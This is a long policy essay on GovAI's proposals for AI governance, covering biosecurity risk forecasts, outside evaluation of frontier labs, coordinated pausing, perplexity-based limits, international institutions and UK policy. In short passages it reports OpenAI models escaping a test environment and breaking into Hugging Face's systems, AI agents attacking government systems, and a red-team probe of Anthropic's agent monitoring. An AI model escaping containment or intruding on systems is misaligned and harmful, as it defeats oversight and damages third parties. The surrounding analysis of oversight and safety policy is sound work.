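Righetti also used a larger survey, which GovAI researchers worked on with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of diagnosing problems in laboratory experiments.

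Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also passed a second threshold, on long-form questions about biological threats.

This does not mean the risk is now 1.5 per cent. People who expected AI to need five more years to do this well on the test may have been imagining a much more capable system than o3, one that was also good at practical laboratory work. The trial with novices suggests that AI can score highly well before it gives much practical help. Still, the experts badly misjudged the pace of progress, which is a reason to prepare safeguards without waiting for them to agree.

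The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Protecting the models included keeping the weights of frontier models private, which is difficult when open models are only months behind.

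Better evidence may narrow the disagreement. When forecasters later saw the results of the novice trial and each other's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

### Letting outsiders check

Developers still run most of the tests and decide what to publish. GovAI researchers have proposed several ways for outsiders to check the developers' work. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* sets out six requirements for good outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means looking for problems nobody has listed in advance. Access and independence can conflict, because a company can withdraw access from a reviewer who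 is too independent.

Some flaws in AI systems are found only by ordinary users or unpaid researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), to which GovAI staff contributed, draws on how software companies handle security bugs. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a way to pass reports on to every affected developer, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

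STREAM is a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts, starting with tests of chemical and biological knowledge (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). A report should explain which danger each test relates to, how the testers scored it, which version of the model they used, how hard they tried to get the model to perform its best, and how well people do on the same questions. It should also state what result would have changed the company's conclusion. This last requirement is especially useful because without it a company can call almost any score reassuring.

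Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. STREAM grades only the reporting, though, so a clear account of a poor test could score well.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

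Testing a finished model from outside also reveals little about how a company uses AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, usually in the company's offices. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from the reports but not unfavourable findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board.

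METR had already tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

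The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. The METR pilot and these promises came before the paper, so GovAI did not originate the practice, but its recommendations could still affect the terms. The terms matter because an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The bank and nuclear inspectors whom Charnock and colleagues cite as models, by contrast, have a legal right to enter.

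### Agreeing when to stop

If a test does reveal a serious danger, a developer that stops alone may simply lose ground. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a joint response in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
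4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause could be voluntary and depend on public pressure, or developers could sign an agreement to pause. They could instead hire a single auditor to test all their models, or a law could require them to test and pause. When developers pause together, a company is penalized much less for finding a danger than if it paused alone.

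Competition law is a serious obstacle, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge, because an agreement between rivals to stop developing products can look like a cartel. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid this, but a government would have to be willing to impose it. Companies would also have trouble trusting each other, because they cannot easily see whether a rival has stopped work on its private servers, and a company that would have to pause after failing a test has a reason to choose easy tests. A shared auditor would help with both problems. Embedded evaluators might help too. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could eventually check whether companies keep promises about the pace of development.

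Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. In November 2026 he proposed that companies adopt common limits in advance, each promising not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the broader case for limits in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November.

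Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25 per cent chance has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the chance rises to 50 per cent. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

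Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute thresholds because it reflects improvements in training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. It is easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. The third drawback is practical, since companies can compare their scores only if they test on the same text, count it in the same units and keep it out of their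 training data.

Companies could adopt these limits individually, which might raise fewer problems under competition law than a signed agreement to pause. But unlike Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the limits would not be tied directly to danger. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker, so companies would still need dangerous-capability tests. They would also have to agree where to set the limits and what counts as adequate monitoring. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged data and proposals but had not announced an agreed limit.

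## Proposals for international institutions

Neither a limit accepted by OpenAI and Anthropic nor a California law would bind a developer in another country. By mid-2023 AI companies and the UN Secretary-General were calling for global oversight of AI, but few people had worked out what it would involve. That summer, Robert Trager of GovAI co-wrote a paper comparing four possible institutions and another with a detailed design for one of them.

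### Eight functions and four institutions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that national rules cannot fully protect even the country that makes them. People can use a model from almost anywhere, so a country with strict rules can still be harmed by a model that a laxer country allowed. Governments also hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground to rivals. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more countries would be able to afford it.

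Ho and colleagues list eight functions that may need international work. Four concern research and access: doing safety research, building agreement on AI's opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four are setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group these functions under four proposed institutions.

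| Proposed institution | Precedents | Purpose | Main weakness conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Establish what experts agree on | There is little research to assess, and governments may politicise the work |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The international bodies for aviation, nuclear energy and money laundering | Set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance | Standards may lag behind AI, and states may not join |
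| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries; the international nuclear fuel bank | Give underserved countries access to advanced AI | Access alone may achieve little, and it may spread dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Pool researchers and compute for technical safety work | Companies may withhold their models, and may lose safety staff to the project |

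The commission's job would be hard because research on advanced AI was far less developed than the climate research available to the IPCC. For one recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers. Broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder, so Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less formal panels might do better.

The collaborative could use its AI to repair security flaws or detect attacks, and could offer access as a reward to countries that accept safety rules. But systems capable of that work would also be open to misuse. A safety project faces a milder version of this problem, because some of its research would require access to model weights, which companies guard closely. Ho and colleagues point out that studies of a model's internal workings can often use older, less sensitive models.

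### Certifying countries instead of companies

A month later, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out a version of the governance organisation. Their scheme leaves out AI that states build under their own authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. It would work as follows:

1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries do the same.
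2. A group of countries founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which sets minimum standards together with regulators and companies.
3. The IAIO examines each country's AI laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass. It does not certify companies.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
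5. In a stricter version, a country has to write these trade bans into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

The fifth step is meant to solve a common problem with treaties. Punishing a country that breaks the rules means losing trade, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. If the bans are already law everywhere, the punishment happens unless governments act to prevent it.

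As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, companies that do large amounts of training, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU AI Act's, though they expect the number to change. A country without the staff to inspect its companies could ask the International AI Organization (IAIO) to inspect them, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

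### If a country refuses to join

The scheme should work well against a small country whose AI companies make 80 per cent of their sales in member countries. If meeting the standards would cost 5 per cent of sales, the country would lose more by staying out than by complying, and a ban on chip exports to it would add to the loss.

The import rules would work much less well against the United States. Members would have to give up American AI and many goods made with its help, since Trager and colleagues want the rules to cover any AI involved in developing a product. A German carmaker whose engineers used an American chatbot could not sell its cars in other member countries. Few governments would enforce that for long. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key country left the strict version, others might follow, leaving only the weaker version or nothing at all.

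Members would have less left to threaten China with, because the United States already restricts chip exports to it. A trade ban would also do little to stop people using Chinese models whose weights are public, because customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt. The scheme therefore puts the most pressure on the countries that are least important to frontier AI, unless both the United States and China join at the start.

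A government could also escape the rules by moving its most advanced work into a military project. Trager and colleagues focused on civilian AI because arms control is slow and companies were doing most of the leading research. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues hoped civilian rules would become a testing ground for military ones, but strict rules could also give governments a reason to take over civilian projects.

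### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three organisations that audit governments and leave enforcement to other states.

| Organisation | What it checks | What can happen to a country that fails |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a government oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic | Other countries can ban its airlines |
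| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a government applies the shipping rules | Ports can turn away or detain its ships |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A country's laws on money laundering, and whether they work | It goes on a public "black" or "grey" list |

The evidence that these organisations work is encouraging but limited. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft and pilot training improved greatly over the same period, so the decline is only partly due to ICAO. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but that figure doesn't measure crime and, as Trager and colleagues note, the amount of money laundering is very hard to estimate.

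AI also differs from all three industries. Officials can stop an aeroplane when it lands or a ship when it docks, but a model can arrive as a file. Money laundering is the closest match, since money also moves electronically, but most of it passes through banks that governments already supervise. Cloud companies could play a similar role for AI, which was the premise of GovAI's proposal for customer checks, though someone with their own chips can run a downloaded model without them.

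The great powers also have similar interests in aviation, because none of them benefits from plane crashes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the powers' interests in AI diverge more, and are therefore unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN.

### Inspectors, secrets and the nuclear comparison

OpenAI's leaders had proposed a different model in May 2023, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Trager and colleagues argue that this model fits AI poorly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies declarations only from countries without nuclear weapons, while inspectors of frontier AI would have to start with the most advanced countries. The agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can cause long delays. Some countries are also thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and an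 inspector at a leading AI company could learn valuable secrets there.

The IAIO would avoid this by leaving inspection of the leading companies to their own governments. But the countries with the most dangerous models would then mostly supervise themselves, and the IAIO would have to judge their regulators without seeing much of what the regulators see. It could track who owns advanced chips, which would help reveal large undeclared projects but not whether a regulator had accepted a careless safety test.

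In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the fullest critique of such proposals, Leicht argues that this problem could be fatal. Earlier civilian agreements rarely required countries to reveal anything important to their security. To verify an AI agreement, governments would have to give outsiders access to model weights and training methods, or trust another country's regulator. He therefore thinks AI governance resembles disarmament more than aviation. Researchers have made progress on verification technology, but governments also have to believe the results. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of past security agreements, lists verification and the response to violations among the unsolved questions.

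### Rivalry and timing

Leicht mainly argues that no major power has a strong reason to sign. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI. It would not join a Chinese scheme, and would be suspicious of any ally that did. Smaller powers lack leverage, and the United States and China may see their proposals as attempts to catch up. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also see rivalry between states as a serious obstacle, along with weak international institutions and disagreement about priorities. They would rather strengthen existing organisations than found a new one.

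Leicht adds that opinions on AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. A treaty that starts as a matter of consumer protection may become one of national security, and heads of government will then reopen what their officials agreed. Trager and colleagues were more hopeful, citing the 52 governments that negotiated the aviation convention in about a month in 1944. They wanted governments to agree on the regime's structure within six months of a global summit. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin with a very partial consensus and use trade to draw in the rest.

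Starting with a club that excludes China is reasonable, but it does not remove the rivalry and might encourage a second club. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the United States instead develop rules at home that other countries could copy, and be ready to cooperate if a brief opportunity arises.

### Poorer countries and company authors

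Poorer countries have a different complaint, that they could lose trade for failing to meet standards written largely by richer countries, for technology that poorer countries do not build. Trager and colleagues propose giving them seats on the board and help with inspections. They also suggest reserving places for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for ten nuclear countries, since powerful states may otherwise stay out. This is realistic, but it gives poorer countries good reason to doubt that their seats would bring much influence.

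Companies also helped to design these institutions. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" had 11 authors, of whom three, including Dafoe, were at Google DeepMind and two more worked for OpenAI, one as a contractor. The certification paper had 12 authors, two of them at Microsoft. Under the scheme it proposes, international inspectors would enter a leading company only if that company's government wanted them to, which protects secrets but also suits the companies.

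The scheme is not especially lenient towards companies, however, since it includes licences they could lose, which none of the American state laws has. Companies also have much of the knowledge needed to write good standards, so regulators can hardly ignore them. A better safeguard is to limit their votes. Trager and colleagues describe how the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to economic, social and environmental groups, so that business cannot outvote the other two.

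### Doing less, and offering more

Two later papers answer parts of these objections. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of AI policy need international cooperation. It covers nine policy areas and considers four reasons for governments to cooperate: harm crosses borders, companies can move to places with weaker rules, some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and different national systems need to work together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that took part, lists GovAI among the collaborators.

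The case was strong for five areas: oversight of cloud providers, tracing the origin of AI-generated content, testing models, monitoring incidents, and risk management procedures. It was weaker or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. Trager and Lennart Heim worked on both this paper and the certification scheme, which had listed algorithmic bias as a possible target for the IAIO and used chip exports as leverage. The shorter list is easier to negotiate because, for example, two governments can share reports of AI accidents without agreeing on privacy or letting anyone inspect a company's weights.

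The other approach is to offer countries something in return for joining. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the benefits of AI. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between countries sharing the resources for developing AI, access to advanced models, and money. The windfall clause that GovAI researchers had proposed earlier is a way of sharing money.

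One precedent for such bargains is the Nagoya Protocol, part of the UN's biodiversity treaty. Sastry and colleagues note that, put crudely, it is a deal in which countries receive payment for their genetic resources. In AI, countries could receive access to models in return for adopting safety standards. GovAI also suggests that sharing could make losing an AI race seem less bad and so reduce the pressure to take risks.

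One of the reasons GovAI lists is winning market share for American technology against China's, which conflicts with using access to promote safety. The more conditions the United States attaches, the more attractive a Chinese offer without conditions becomes. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) also argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the two countries strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. Access to models provides less leverage than it did in 2023 because open models are now so close to the frontier, but compute and money would be harder to replace.

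### What existed by late 2026

The proposal for an expert commission has come closest to being carried out, and two versions now exist. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments asked for at the 2023 Bletchley summit. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It makes no policy recommendations, and its writers had full control of the content, whereas governments approve the IPCC's key documents line by line. This arrangement is close to the less formal panel that Ho and colleagues thought might work better. The report's advisory panel includes people nominated by 29 countries, among them China but not the United States.

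Sam Manning of GovAI belonged to the writing group for the 2026 edition, GovAI as an organisation reviewed a draft, and Garfinkel, Anderljung and Righetti gave informal comments. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, is listed as independent but was at GovAI when he co-wrote the paper on benefit sharing. GovAI therefore had some influence over the text, but it is hard to say how much, since Manning was one of more than 20 people in the writing group.

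The other version is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 with 40 experts from all regions. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a week before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Ho and colleagues had worried that politics would interfere with such a body. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, similarly wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and loses its authority if the balance fails. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thought the preliminary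 report had already failed that test. He objected that its definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems, and argued that this attempt at neutrality was itself political. The definition's wording matters because governments may copy it into law.

The safety report and the UN panel both came after the paper by Ho and colleagues and resemble its proposal, but a shared idea explains the resemblance better than the paper's influence does. The paper itself cites a 2018 article that had already proposed a body like the IPCC for AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, now chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, but he is also one of the world's best-known AI researchers and an obvious choice to lead either project.

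No organisation resembles the IAIO. The EU's AI Act makes access to a large market depend on meeting its rules, but those rules apply to companies and not to the countries they come from. The American AI Diffusion Framework of 2025 was closer to the export half of the scheme. It sorted countries into three tiers, as Leicht describes, and only the top tier could import advanced chips without limits. But it was a short-lived policy of one government, not an international standard.

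The network of national AI safety institutes does some of the less controversial work, but it cannot certify a country or restrict its trade. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the British and American institutes, which have limited staff, could avoid duplicating work by giving others early access to their research and testing methods. The two institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. Dennis, Clare and colleagues found that sharing tests is one of the areas with the strongest case for cooperation, but their paper came out at about the same time as the joint test, so it cannot have prompted it.

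The collaborative and the joint safety project remain proposals. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic mechanism for sharing AI's benefits. The 2026 safety report shows the need for one, estimating that over half the population uses AI in some countries but probably less than a tenth in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Open models have made access cheaper, but they don't come with the training, infrastructure or safety conditions that Ho and colleagues had in mind.

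*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used the name International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO) for a proposed body with binding powers to make and enforce rules. That same year, Cihon, Maas and Kemp, two of whom were affiliated with GovAI, compared a single organisation with a collection of smaller ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* The 2023 proposal was original in combining the certification of countries with trade restrictions. No government has adopted it, though *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty, cites it.

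The present arrangement of several overlapping institutions is much closer to what Klein and Patrick (2024) predicted in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* than to a single institution. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) consider this an advantage because networks can keep up with AI better than a central body. But networks can also leave important jobs undone, and so far nobody checks whether countries enforce their own AI rules.

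The summits also did not start the process that Trager and colleagues had hoped for. After Bletchley and Seoul, governments met in Paris in February 2025 and in Delhi in 2026. Leicht blames the host of the Paris meeting for dropping the British focus on safety. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's technology minister tied safety to fair access to compute and data. For a country in India's position, sharing the benefits may be the more persuasive reason to cooperate.

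Leicht expects governments to make binding agreements only after a crisis, and he advises researchers to prepare short, narrow proposals for that moment. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in summer 2026 was a small test of this. That September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the UN Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders and that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. It responded far faster than a treaty conference could, but its findings do not bind governments.

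## Advising the UK government and drafting the EU code

GovAI was already helping British officials when Britain hosted the first of the summits that Trager and colleagues hoped would lead to an international regulator. It wrote memos for the British government in 2023 and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GovAI says these secondments gave the department "implementation capacity", which suggests that the staff carried out policy as well as advising on it. In 2024 GovAI also lent people to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and published papers on safety cases with it. Markus Anderljung had earlier been seconded to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work.

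Someone on secondment works for the department's managers, so a policy they help to write is the department's, though they may still bring GovAI's ideas with them. GovAI's annual reports do not include the memos' recommendations or list the policies its staff worked on, so outsiders cannot compare the advice with what the government did. The joint papers, however, are public and show that AISI valued working with GovAI.

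### Advice for the Bletchley summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The idea came from outside GovAI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), GovAI's history of British AI policy, traces it to a House of Lords committee that proposed a summit in 2018. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead one.

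GovAI then held a small expert workshop, without government involvement, on what the summit should achieve. Its director, Garfinkel, and one of its researchers, Heim, wrote up the suggestions in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which the blog post *on the uk summit* dates to 10 July. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

| Suggested outcome | What happened |
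|---|---|
| A joint statement by states, at least recognising extreme safety risks as a global priority | The Bletchley Declaration, with 29 signatories, noted particular risks from frontier AI |
| First steps towards international institutions | An international scientific report on AI, but no new organisation |
| Publicity for British policies, including model testing and plans for licensing | Britain launched the first national AI safety institute but proposed no licences |
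| Promises from companies, such as a minimum share of resources for safety or a pause if a model failed certain tests | Companies endorsed working with governments on testing, and the government encouraged them to publish safety policies |
| Better understanding of the risks | Hard to measure |
| Annual summits | South Korea hosted the next one in May 2024 and France another in February 2025 |

The blog post could have influenced the summit's five objectives, which Sunak's office published two months later, on 10 September. Four of them roughly match items on the list, but the list is so broad that almost any successful summit would have matched much of it. The more unusual suggestions, such as licensing, conditional pauses and minimum spending on safety, did not become commitments at Bletchley.

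Many others besides GovAI gave the government input. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, describes its own conversations inside and outside government in *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government said it had gathered feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders". The match is therefore weak evidence that GovAI changed the summit.

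### Whether to invite China

The workshop's most specific suggestion was about inviting China to the summit. Several participants thought this might be the only chance to include it, because the OECD and the G7 would leave it out and the UN might move too slowly. They also thought China would be more willing to follow rules it had helped write, and that its policy might soon become harder to influence. But if China came, others could lose enthusiasm and people might speak less freely. One participant opposed an invitation, and Garfinkel and Heim did not settle the question.

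Sunak invited China despite opposition from within his party. According to Ritchie and colleagues, his team thought that an agreement without China would mean far less. That is close to the workshop's reasoning, but officials could easily have reached that view on their own. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the Declaration.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as supporters of joint work on testing, but not China. Garfinkel and Heim had suggested that smaller meetings could handle subjects that were difficult to discuss with everyone present. Including China early did not secure its steady cooperation. It declined to sign the declaration at the Seoul summit six months later, though it signed the one in Paris.

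Garfinkel, Anderljung and other GovAI researchers called Bletchley "largely a success" in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*. They had advised on the event, so their verdict is not independent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had argued that the summit needed a much wider definition of safety, covering harms from many kinds of AI system. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, complained that Sunak was warning of national security risks without placing any binding duties on companies.

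### A regulator for the most powerful models

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Kyle became technology secretary. But the government did not commit to passing a bill in its first parliamentary session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. Kyle said the government needed some humility in dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the British state.

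GovAI had been discussing British policy with others since before the election. In January 2024 it held a roundtable with the think tank Demos. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) compiles the background reading for that event. In October 2024 GovAI held a workshop with CLTR on options for the expected bill. It has published a short description of the workshop but not the participants' conclusions.

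Its own proposal came in July 2025, in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Ritchie and colleagues wanted an independent regulator with expert staff and the power to enforce three duties:

- **Safety:** a company must not impose intolerable risks on society by developing or releasing a model.
- **Cybersecurity:** it must take measures to prevent theft of the model.
- **Transparency:** it must give relevant information to the regulator, to users and to companies that build on the model.

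The law would state these duties as principles, the approach that GovAI researchers had recommended in 2024. It could apply to models above a compute threshold, either a fixed 10^26 FLOP or a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. The regulator could later consider a model's data, number of users or dangerous capabilities. The broad wording postpones the hardest decision, what counts as an intolerable risk, until after Parliament has voted.

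Ritchie and colleagues also considered making AISI the regulator. They leaned towards keeping it separate, because companies might cooperate less with researchers who could punish them. AISI would advise the regulator, much as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise within government.

Ritchie and colleagues answer three objections. One, shared by Howard, is that the law should regulate the uses of AI instead of its development. They reply that most safety law covers several stages. For example, a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. They add that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few models, a fault in one could cause trouble everywhere, as the failure of a large bank can.

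Another objection is that regulation would hold back economic growth. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of the gains to come from using AI, not from building it, so careful rules for a few developers need not slow growth much. This holds only if those developers keep offering their models in Britain. The third objection is that they might leave rather than meet requirements that nobody else imposes, since Britain is a smaller market than the EU. Ritchie and colleagues therefore want British rules to follow the EU's rules and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul.

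That makes departures less likely, but it also limits what a British law could achieve. If companies already do everything the law requires, its main benefit is to let the regulator act when one of them stops. That power is still worth having because many companies have weakened their voluntary promises to pause.

### No frontier AI bill by December 2026

By autumn 2026 Labour had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sat in the Cabinet. Pressure for a law had grown after AI agents attacked government systems in several countries. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made developing a frontier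 language model there illegal.

A lawyer Breese quotes thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Ritchie and colleagues had already described a bigger gap, which is that a company can train its model in a country that allows the copying and then offer it in Britain. Even a real ban on training in Britain would not affect the American and Chinese models that people there use.

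Four days later, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said he would not rely on law alone. In his written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from new AI threats.

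The government proposed an amendment to that bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, ministers would gain some of the powers that GovAI wanted for a regulator. But the amendment concerns cyber security, and a power to inspect a company does not oblige the company to keep its models safe.

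On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and opposed making independent testing before release a legal requirement. He feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and said that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for pre-release testing to become normal. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

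Ritchie and colleagues had anticipated Reynolds's argument, and their answer is fairly good on sales, because a company that already meets the EU's requirements would gain little by leaving Britain over similar ones. Their answer is weaker on early access. Officials fear that AISI could lose its chance to examine American models before release if Britain creates a new regulator, and a company could withdraw that access while continuing to sell to British customers. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator might help, but a company annoyed with the British government may not care about the separation.

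Narayan had spoken at GovAI's London office in November 2025, at an event about the two years since Bletchley. Another speaker was Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, who had co-written "Frontier AI Regulation". GovAI clearly had access to the people responsible for the policy. Yet 13 months later the government had rejected the kind of law that GovAI proposed. This is one of the few cases where the evidence on influence is clear, because GovAI did not persuade ministers on the main question, though it may have affected the details.

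### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU, unlike Britain, has binding rules for frontier developers in its AI Act. Companies can comply with the Act without signing the Code of Practice, but signing makes it simpler to show that they comply.

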